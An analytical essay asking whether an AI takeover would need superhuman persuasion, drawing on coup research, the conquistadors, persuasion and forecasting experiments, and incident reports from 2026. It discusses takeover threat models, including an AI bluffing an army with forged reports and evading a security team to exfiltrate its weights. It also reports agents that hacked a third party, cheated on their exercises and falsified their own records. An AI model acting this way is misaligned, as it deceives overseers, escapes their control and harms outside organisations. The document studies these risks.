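In his 2014 book *Seizing power*, Naunihal Singh used 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and his own data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to study why some coups succeed. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Each person's choice then depends on what they expect everyone else to do, according to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of the book. Singh rejects two familiar explanations, that a coup is a small battle won by the stronger side and that it is a kind of election among the powerful won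 by the more popular side.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose in a coup. They wanted to be on the winning side and did not want their soldiers to die for a lost cause. This helps explain why coups are rarely bloody.

A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose an officer puts a value *w* on ending up with the winners and an extra value *v* on standing by the government, which he prefers. He thinks the rebels will win with probability *p*. Joining them is worth *pw* to him, and staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*)*w* + *v*, so he joins if

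*p* > ½ + *v* ÷ 2*w*

If loyalty to the government matters a fifth as much to a soldier as being on the winning side, he joins the rebels once he thinks they have more than a 60% chance of winning. If it matters three-fifths as much, the threshold is 80%. If it matters as much or more, he never joins. A plotter can try to weaken the soldier's loyalty by arguing that the government deserves to fall, or raise his estimate of the rebels' chances by making them look certain to win. Singh claims that successful plotters raise the estimate.

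Coup plotters use a tactic Singh calls "making a fact". Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, also titled *Seizing Power*, describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup. This is why plotters rush to the radio station. Singh thinks they should use the broadcast to announce that they have won and that everyone who matters supports them, rather than to air their grievances. If enough officers believe this, it becomes true. Hugo Chávez's coup attempt against the Venezuelan president Carlos Andrés Pérez had wide support, but Singh attributes its failure to the plotters' garbled message.

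### Moscow, August 1991

The coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, fits the battle theory worst. The plotters had the support of the top military officers and far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. They held Gorbachev for three days before the coup collapsed.

Neither side could silence the other. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin and his aides ran a misinformation campaign portraying the plotters as decrepit old men with no support, whose officers and soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and they called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

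An account published by San José State University describes the same hours from the attackers' side. The army, the KGB (the security service) and the Interior Ministry's troops were to storm the building together at one in the morning. The attack was postponed until three and then never happened. The army was waiting for the KGB to begin, the KGB for the army, and the Interior Ministry's troops for both. Any one of them might have attacked if it had been sure the others would too.

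Yeltsin's side won mostly through control of information. It had to change what the generals expected of one another, but it did not need to convert any of them to democracy. Force still mattered, because the generals were guessing who would win a fight, but the side with more force lost. Persuasion in the ordinary sense probably played some part too. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described a military "riven by uncertainty and differences over where its true duty lay", which suggests that some officers were considering more than who would win.

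An officer who joins the side he expects to win is acting in his own interest as he sees it, so the limit on persuasion that Kapoor and Narayanan predict would not protect a government here. Bluffing that "we have already won" takes credibility and reach, not unusual eloquence. A general has both, which may be why Singh finds that coups led from the top succeed more often than those led by junior officers. An AI with access to an army's communications could gain both by sending false reports under real officers' names, and it could read the replies to learn who was wavering.

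### Where bluffing fails

Singh's reviewers accept his main idea but doubt that it explains as much as he says. Sutton points out that the statistical support comes from two patterns, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of earlier coups. Generals may succeed simply because they command more troops. Orbach objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that the data start in 1950, leaving out the earlier coups he knows best.

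He uses two of these to argue that ideology matters. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them, and for a few hours some believed it. Then Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even the plotters' supporters began to desert, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against a living Hitler. In February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. The emperor then ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself, after which nobody influential could support the rebels.

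The model above is consistent with both cases. Loyalty to Hitler or to the emperor raised *v* for many officers and lowered *p* for the rest, who knew how their colleagues felt. A plotter, human or AI, can only bluff within the limits of what officers already believe about each other, and those limits were narrow in both armies.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* finds a similar problem in one of Singh's own examples. In Ghana in 1967, rebels controlled the message well enough to keep senior officers from acting against them, but the coup failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government met and arrested the plotters. The review concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

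It is also getting harder to control what officers hear. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a major newspaper. President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. Orbach expects future plotters to need allies in the media and a better story than their opponents', which would make a coup more like an election campaign than Singh allows. If Orbach is right, skill at persuasion will matter more in future coups than it did in Ghana.

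Niger's attempt of August 2026 suggests a different conclusion. Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) describes attacks on the presidential palace, the national broadcaster and the airport, the usual coup targets in the region, although the government called it a mutiny. The rebels never fully controlled the broadcaster and published no statement. Their reinforcements from the provinces set out too late, or loyal forces stopped them on the way. In the 2023 coup, by contrast, the plotters had spent about 24 hours winning over well-known commanders. Exploding drones from Russian troops stationed at the airport seem to have ended the fighting there in 2026. The Russians were not waiting to see which side Niger's officers would take, so no bluff aimed at those officers could have stopped them. Rumours would likewise have no effect on the machine soldiers that plotters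 have in the AI coup scenarios.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Coups start inside a state, but an AI system with its own aims may be more like an invader that arrives with few followers and little local knowledge. In a post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looks for precedents in three early sixteenth-century conquests.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage, beat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and then fought his way out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and won. Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised to come in peace, ambushed the emperor, ruled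 through him and later killed him, and took the capital in alliance with some of the Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, against rivals who had more cannons than he did in several battles.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He suggests the invaders also relied on strategic and diplomatic cunning learned in earlier conquests, such as how to find allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. He infers that a takeover may need neither godlike technology nor an AI that can persuade anyone of anything. It might look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers who end up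 in charge.

In the final assault on the Aztec capital, locals outnumbered Spaniards in Cortés's army by at least 80 to 1. Most of his persuasion went into recruiting them. Many resented Aztec rule, and the city of Tlaxcala was already thinking about rebellion. Cortés offered people with a grievance a better chance of winning, much as a coup leader does with an undecided colonel. Some cities joined him and then left when his prospects changed. The deception came later, when the Spanish broke their treaties and ruled their former allies. Cortés also took hostages, but that was force rather than persuasion. Human diplomats did all of the persuading, so it did not require superhuman skill.

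Critics replied that the conquests in the Americas succeeded mainly because smallpox and other Old World infections had killed so many people that the invaders faced societies in ruins. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. He says smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, that it also struck Cortés's local allies, and that Cortés still had to defeat an enormous army. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given after more reading, Kokotajlo says his overall opinion has not changed.

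His answer on disease is fairly good for Mexico and weaker for Peru, where the epidemic and the civil war came before Pizarro. The argument over technology is harder to settle. One reader cites a military historian who puts Native American weapons thousands of years behind those of Old World farming societies, and another notes that small groups of horsemen routed thousands of Inca troops who had never learned to fight cavalry. If the gap was that wide, Mexico and Peru are precedents for an AI with much better weapons, and weak evidence about one with slightly better cunning. That would leave only Afonso's campaign to support the argument about cunning. His rivals were closer to him in technology, but his ships were still better than theirs, and he had the more modest aim of holding ports rather than conquering empires.

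Kokotajlo adds that his conclusion becomes stronger if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning. This is true for persuasion, since a takeover would then need it even less, but it does not show that a small advantage in technology is enough.

### Dictators and the market for power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026), the post about an AI that backs many ambitious people at once, argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over large states, a superintelligence should be able to do at least as much through a human front man. It also argues that this much power would be enough for an AI, because twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

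An obvious objection is that these men may have been lucky to live when a determined extremist could win, while thousands like them died in obscurity. The post answers that Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opening, and that an AI can also wait for a crisis or help one along. It also argues that most dictators were unusually open about wanting power, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years in advance. Because such ambition is rare in the population and common among dictators, the post concludes that it must have helped. One reader remarks that Bonaparte looks more like an opportunist.

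People with this kind of ambition are more likely to become dictators, but ambition alone is a poor predictor of who will. Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, one adult in 1,000 has this ambition, and that nine in ten dictators have it. An ambitious person would then be about 900 times as likely as the average adult to become dictator. But 50,000 people would share that ambition, so even if someone were certain to seize power, each of them would have only about a 1 in 56,000 chance of being that person. An AI that backed 1,000 of them at random, without improving their chances, would have less than a 2% chance of backing the eventual dictator.

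The post's AI would do better than that, because it would drop the failures and only have to notice early who was rising. But if power is something like an efficient market, noticing early is hard. Donors, rivals and journalists are looking for rising politicians too, so by the time a politician's promise is obvious, influence over him is hard to gain. Whole countries can also adapt. In the 1850s, Japan faced Western powers with much better weapons, and it modernised its army and economy quickly enough to keep its independence.

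The post replies that this market has often failed in hard times, and that revolutions are common. The coup figures give some support to each side. Plotters win about half their open attempts, so the market does not protect governments very well. But the 491 attempts amount to only about 4% of country-years, and one reason they are rare is that would-be plotters expect others to stop them.

A sceptic on the forum LessWrong goes further and doubts that extraordinary political talent exists. The sceptic argues that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, never repeatedly in different political settings, and that charisma may be a name we give afterwards to the right person in the right place. The sceptic adds that hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work, and that skill in sales matters only up to a fairly low bar, beyond which success depends mostly on finding the right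 customers and making many attempts.

A politician who wins supreme power usually stays in that country and has no reason to start again in another, so the lack of repeated successes is weaker evidence against individual talent than it looks. Other readers cite Lyndon Johnson, whose biographer Robert Caro makes a strong case for his talent, and argue that the doubts apply better to speeches than to private conversations, where a persuader can adapt to one person. The conquistadors also challenge the sceptical view, because three expeditions from the same part of Europe succeeded in three very different places within a few decades, which is hard to attribute to luck. But the expeditions shared equipment and experience, so they are better evidence for an advantage that a group can learn than for individual genius.

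If the sceptic is right about sales, there is a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI running thousands of copies could still be better than any human at finding the right audience and making many attempts.

### Missing cases

Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte are famous because they won. Nobody has a list of everyone who tried as hard with similar abilities, so we cannot use these three careers to estimate how often such people succeed. The coup data are better because they include failures, although they omit plots that collapsed in secret. For the conquistadors, Kokotajlo points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he did not pick two wins from a long list of similar attempts, but the sample is still very small.

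Every persuader in these cases was also human. A success therefore shows that human skill was enough in those circumstances, but the record cannot confirm or refute a limit on persuasion just above human skill. Failures are equally hard to interpret because, with better persuaders, the Tokyo rebels might have succeeded, or the emperor's order might have defeated them anyway.

None of these plots involved agents that could copy themselves, either. Pizarro fought a civil war against his fellow conquerors, and a rival at home had Afonso demoted. In Moscow, three armed services failed to storm one building because none was sure the others would act. Copies of one AI system would have much less of this conflict and distrust if they shared the same aims and could communicate. Unlike the members of a junta, they would also share their weaknesses, so investigators who learned how to expose one copy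 might be able to expose the rest.

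## Experiments on persuasion and forecasting

Unlike the historical record, experiments can compare people with AI systems at the same task under the same conditions. Researchers have now done this for persuasion and forecasting, the two subjects of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. So far, AI is clearly better than skilled humans at changing strangers' opinions in a text chat, and about as good as the best humans at forecasting.

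### Changing strangers' minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of persuasion, a set of four preregistered experiments. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people recruited online held 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a partner who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

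The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 debaters of world championship standard and 19 professional canvassers. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

On average, AI moved people 13.9 points further towards the proposal than the control conversation did. It outperformed the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

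In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is larger than the 10.8 pence in the first version of the paper, which Clark summarised in *Import AI 462*.

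The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views shifted. Accuracy mattered less, since the number of true claims was a worse predictor than the number of all claims. Participants were also very poor at telling when a partner was making things up.

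Persuasion by text therefore turns out to be one of the few real-world tasks that, like chess, reward speed.

The same result suggests that the AI's lead is limited. Cutting its claims from 37 to 12 reduced the lead by 4.2 points. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers plot it, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. But reading six 294-word messages at 250 words a minute takes about seven minutes, which is already half the conversation. The AI could therefore double its output perhaps once more before the reader ran out of time. This rough estimate covers only one way of persuading people, but it suggests the AI could gain a few more points in a short chat.

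Individual talent made little difference in these chats either. The researchers put the typical spread among persuaders of the same kind at 0.7 points, and no human persuader beat the AI's average. Scott Alexander's argument against a ceiling relied on outliers like Bill Clinton. If such outliers exist, they didn't show up in these text chats with strangers, perhaps because text hides the voice, face and reputation that Clinton relied on. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

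The effects of a single conversation also faded. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments responded, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier persuasion by the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave. The team had not preregistered this follow-up, but the decline is too steep for that to matter much.

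### When agreeing costs something

People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus, so these experiments barely test the prediction's condition about self-interest. A few others come closer to testing it.

The best of these experiments is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025). They paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some took the quiz alone, and the rest chatted with a partner who tried to steer them to a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or another online participant, who was paid for doing so. On average, the partner had to argue for the wrong answer on half of the questions, chosen at random, and believing the partner on those questions cost the quiz taker money.

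When a persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers followed the AI 89% of the time and humans 85% of the time. When a persuader argued for the wrong answer, they followed the AI 46% of the time and humans 35% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Deceptive humans lowered that to 62%, and the deceptive AI lowered it to 55%, about twice as large a drop.

The AI began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from the questions on which it argued for a wrong answer. After seeing through such an attempt, quiz takers followed the AI's later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Catching a human lying had no such effect. One possible reason is that the AI repeated the same rhetorical patterns, which makes persuasion easier to recognise. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek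 v3, had no significant overall lead over the humans but was still better at deceiving.

This is a problem for an AI that has to deceive the same people repeatedly, but much less of one for the AI adviser in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, which gives a politician good advice for a long time before it lies to him. The experiment's human deceivers were ordinary participants offered a bonus, and a professional fraudster might have done much better. The quiz takers also knew that their partner's help might be unhelpful, so they were more wary than most people are with a trusted assistant.

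Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested 233 people on financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as conflicts. People who talked to a manipulative AI moved towards the harmful option in 62% of financial cases, against 36% of cases for people who talked to a non-manipulative AI. For emotional decisions the figures were 42% and 13%. The trial shows that people are easy to steer towards bad choices, but it doesn't show whether an AI does this better than a skilled human.

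Effects on opinion don't reliably predict effects on behaviour. Members of Hackenburg's team reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Across their two experiments, with 14,779 people, the persuasion attempts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Supplying information drove the change in attitudes, but they found no evidence that it drove the change in behaviour. An AI that persuades by supplying many claims may therefore have less of an advantage when it needs people to act.

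In all these studies, only the target could argue back. In *This House Debates AI*, by contrast, the language model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates, and independent raters chose the winners. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. The model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. Still, against competent opponents it performed only as well as a strong human, and most scenarios include competent opponents.

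### AI forecasters and superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases such as Yahoo! Finance. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still modestly outperformed the best model. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that the gap had probably closed.

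Good Judgment, a company built around human superforecasters, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and that the statistics linking the two become less reliable every month. This is a reasonable complaint, though the company has an interest in the answer. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October results made a point in the AI systems' favor, noting that the results compared a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters. That median is harder to match than one expert because it usually beats most of the group's members.

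The benchmark's market questions are also a poor test of superhuman skill, because forecasters see the market price before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the site as of 11 August. Of those with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. The superforecaster median and an AI system called Cassi came closest. If the best humans and the best AI both do slightly worse than the price, the reason could be a limit on what anyone can predict, or that the price already contains nearly all the public information.

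Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 8.9 to 20.0 points a question in four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, by Ben Wilson of Metaculus, reports a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026. The newest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the professionals a lead of 0.26 points. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

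One season is too short to reveal small differences, however. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.7 to 21.8 points in the third quarter of 2024. If the intervals are still that wide, either side could be several points better without the results showing it. Combining more bots doesn't necessarily improve their forecasts, either. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, doing far worse than the ten best bots.

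An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that season, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten.

A tournament win is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it sounds. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of 70% and another always says 60%. Over fifty independent questions, about the number in a Metaculus Cup, the worse forecaster would still get the better Brier score about one time in five. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is usually both good and lucky. A forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen makes a similar point in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), comparing the recent tournaments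 to exhibition matches.

He attributes the AI's progress to speed and capacity, since it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He now thinks hard-to-quantify human judgement matters less than he once did, because forecasters often use it when they have no time for analysis. In forecasting as in persuasion, much of the AI's strength seems to come from doing more work than a person can.

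In November, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. There is good evidence that they equal the best humans, but not yet that they beat them, since the professionals were still slightly ahead two weeks later.

### How the prediction has fared

In May 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology* claimed that both halves of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction were already failing, but its evidence was weak. On forecasting, it cited a remaining gap of about 20% between AI models and superforecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. Parity seems to have arrived a year early, which supports those who expect fast progress. But Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained humans, and parity is what they would expect if human forecasters are near the limit of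 what is possible.

Alexander says the test is whether AI levels off near human level or keeps improving. In July he expected to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two. The bots gained nearly 19 points on the professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but only one more by the summer. That last change was too small to be statistically significant. The slowdown could be the start of a plateau or just noise, so the forecasting half is neither confirmed nor refuted yet.

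On persuasion, the critique relied on a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and the AI came out ahead in 64% of the debates. The human opponents were other participants, but the prediction is about trained persuaders. A month after the critique, Hackenburg and colleagues published the first version of a study that compared AI with professionals. In text conversations about policy, the AI had roughly twice the effect of the professionals. This contradicts the reasoning behind the prediction, which held that human persuaders are essentially near the limit. By the definition used here, AI is modestly superhuman at this task, and a persuasion ceiling that covered ordinary opinion change would be false.

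Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, as they worded it, has not been refuted, partly because nobody has tested it properly. The quiz experiment comes closest to contradicting it, since the AI was better than paid humans at persuading people to choose answers that lost them money. But the paid persuaders had no training, the sums were small, and the people being persuaded thought they were acting in their own interest. Nobody has compared an AI with professional fraudsters or recruiters of spies when the target could lose a job or life savings, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

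The condition about tools is also untested. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't use AI-written text. The debaters improved with coaching between conversations but had no help during them. A canvasser with prepared facts to paste in would probably have narrowed the gap, since the AI's lead came from volume. In forecasting, top humans already use AI to find information, so their scores partly reflect its help.

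### Why a good forecaster isn't yet a good plotter

Forecasting contests test predictions of what will happen, but a plotter needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if he does one thing rather than another. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. A year later, the institute's experts told Alexander that AI was improving but still behind top superforecasters, though they had no good measurement yet.

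Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose protests usually follow when a government closes a newspaper. The closures might cause the protests, or an economic crisis might cause both. A plotter should worry about closing a newspaper only if the closures cause the protests. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*, to find out whether AI can separate cause from correlation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real government.

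Forecasting is also less useful against opponents who can react. Say an AI system wants to smuggle its weights out of a data centre by one of two network routes, and the security team can watch only one route each night. If the team watches the first route on 70% of nights, an AI that forecasts well will use the second and get through 70% of the time. But if the team suspects that something is studying its habits, it can choose a route by coin toss each night. The AI then has a 50% chance whichever route it uses, however well it forecasts.

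Forecasting tournaments don't test predictions against people who react to them. A Metaculus bot's prediction doesn't change an election result, but a general who discovers that someone is anticipating his orders will change them. The plotter is protected mainly because the security team doesn't know it has an opponent. This is why the AI systems in the scenarios gain so much from secrecy, and why access to email would help them more than better forecasting would.

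Takeovers also differ from the events that forecasters have shown they can predict. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, but there is no such record for the first AI takeover. This method has already done badly on AI. Alexander lists as one failure a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. Start-ups improve their forecasting bots partly by limiting them to old information and replaying past events until they do better, but they can't do this for a plot against a particular government.

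There are reasons to expect AI to become useful to planners anyway. One AI forecast took Alexander five minutes and cost him $8. At that price, an AI could examine all 1,024 combinations of outcomes in a plan with ten yes-or-no uncertainties for about $8,000, a task no human staff would attempt. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the most advanced systems have also begun to write their own questions, and choosing the right question is a large part of planning. But the tournaments don't measure either ability.

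### Between the laboratory and the scenario

As a rough illustration, suppose the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has voted 6–4 to slow down, and a persuader talks privately to each of the six. If each independently has a 48% chance of changing sides, the rate AI achieved among opponents of a policy, there is an 87% chance that at least two will switch and reverse the vote. At the human persuaders' rates of 24–34%, the chance of a reversal is between 44% and 66%. On these numbers, AI makes a real difference, but a good human lobbyist would often succeed too.

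The numbers are probably too high for both. Hackenburg's participants had no responsibility for the policies they discussed, no colleagues to consult and no briefing from the other side. A committee member deciding whether to shut down a dangerous system has all three. The experiments apply best to the step where *AI 2027* most needed superhuman persuasion, winning over a hostile public within a year. The targets there are ordinary people with weakly held views, as in the experiments, and AI does have an edge over human campaigners. But an effect that shrinks from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months would have to be renewed often. It isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people start to discount them, as the quiz takers did.

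The AI in the scenarios would have some advantages that the persuaders in the experiments lacked. It would know its targets far better than a stranger can in a 14-minute chat, and it could talk to them every day. The table compares the experiments with what the scenarios require.

| | Persuasion experiments | Forecasting contests | Takeover and power-grab scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | Paid volunteers, all strangers to the persuader | Nobody, since the forecaster only predicts | Security staff, committee members, generals, rival executives, a hostile public |
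| What is at stake? | An opinion, a £1 bonus or a small quiz payment | Rankings, prize money, trading profits | Careers, liberty, control of a state, survival |
| Who argues back or reacts? | Usually only the target, or a debater in one study | Nobody reacts to the forecast | Colleagues, rivals, journalists and perhaps other AI systems |
| How long must it last? | Measured within minutes, with 1.9 of 12.9 points left after a median of ten months | Until each question closes | Months or years, without discovery |
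| What does the AI know? | What the target types in a short chat | Public information, plus some paid data | Private messages, habits and fears of the people involved |
| How many attempts? | One or a few conversations per person | One set of questions a season | Daily contact with millions, but perhaps only one chance with a key opponent |

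## What AI systems did in the real world in 2025 and 2026

The volunteers in the experiments had agreed to talk to a persuader. In 2026 AI systems also acted on people and organisations without their consent, and investigators recorded what happened. Most of these cases began as tests that went wrong, so they can't show how a plot against a government would go. The advantages that AI systems used in these cases have so far mostly been numbers, speed and hacking.

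### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards, and had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

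OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days there in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone on exercises. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and many agents that received one started looking for a way to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up a message board that other agents could find. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

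The agents owed much of this to copying and coordination. One agent acted as an organiser, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, with other agents passing the work on. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the test so that the rest could learn from the result. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. But the agents also got into conflicts and duplicated work, and METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped them overall. By 13 July, the agents had not found the general way to cheat that they were looking for.

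METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were inclined to help their "peers". A human who asked 533 strangers to join a crime would expect many to refuse and at least one to call the police. The agents' behaviour is the best evidence so far that copies of similar systems trust one another more easily than human conspirators do.

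In METR's account of the attack, the agents got in through technical weaknesses, and no step depended on persuading a human. The persuasion METR describes took place between agents, when recruiters pressed others to take on the risky experiments. One recruiter argued that another agent had already spoiled its own chances and so had nothing to lose by helping hundreds of others, which is the argument a competent human organiser would have made. Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of those METR examined did so on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the falsification was aimed at the automated scorer, not people.

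The agents misjudged how they would be scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which means much of their effort went into getting around a safeguard that didn't exist. More than a thousand agents shared this wrong guess, and having so many of them did not correct it.

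Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one person's forecast, and he runs a rival company. But even this scenario relies on hacking and copying and would work without persuasion.

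### The maintainer who refused

Later the same month, an AI agent did try to persuade a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

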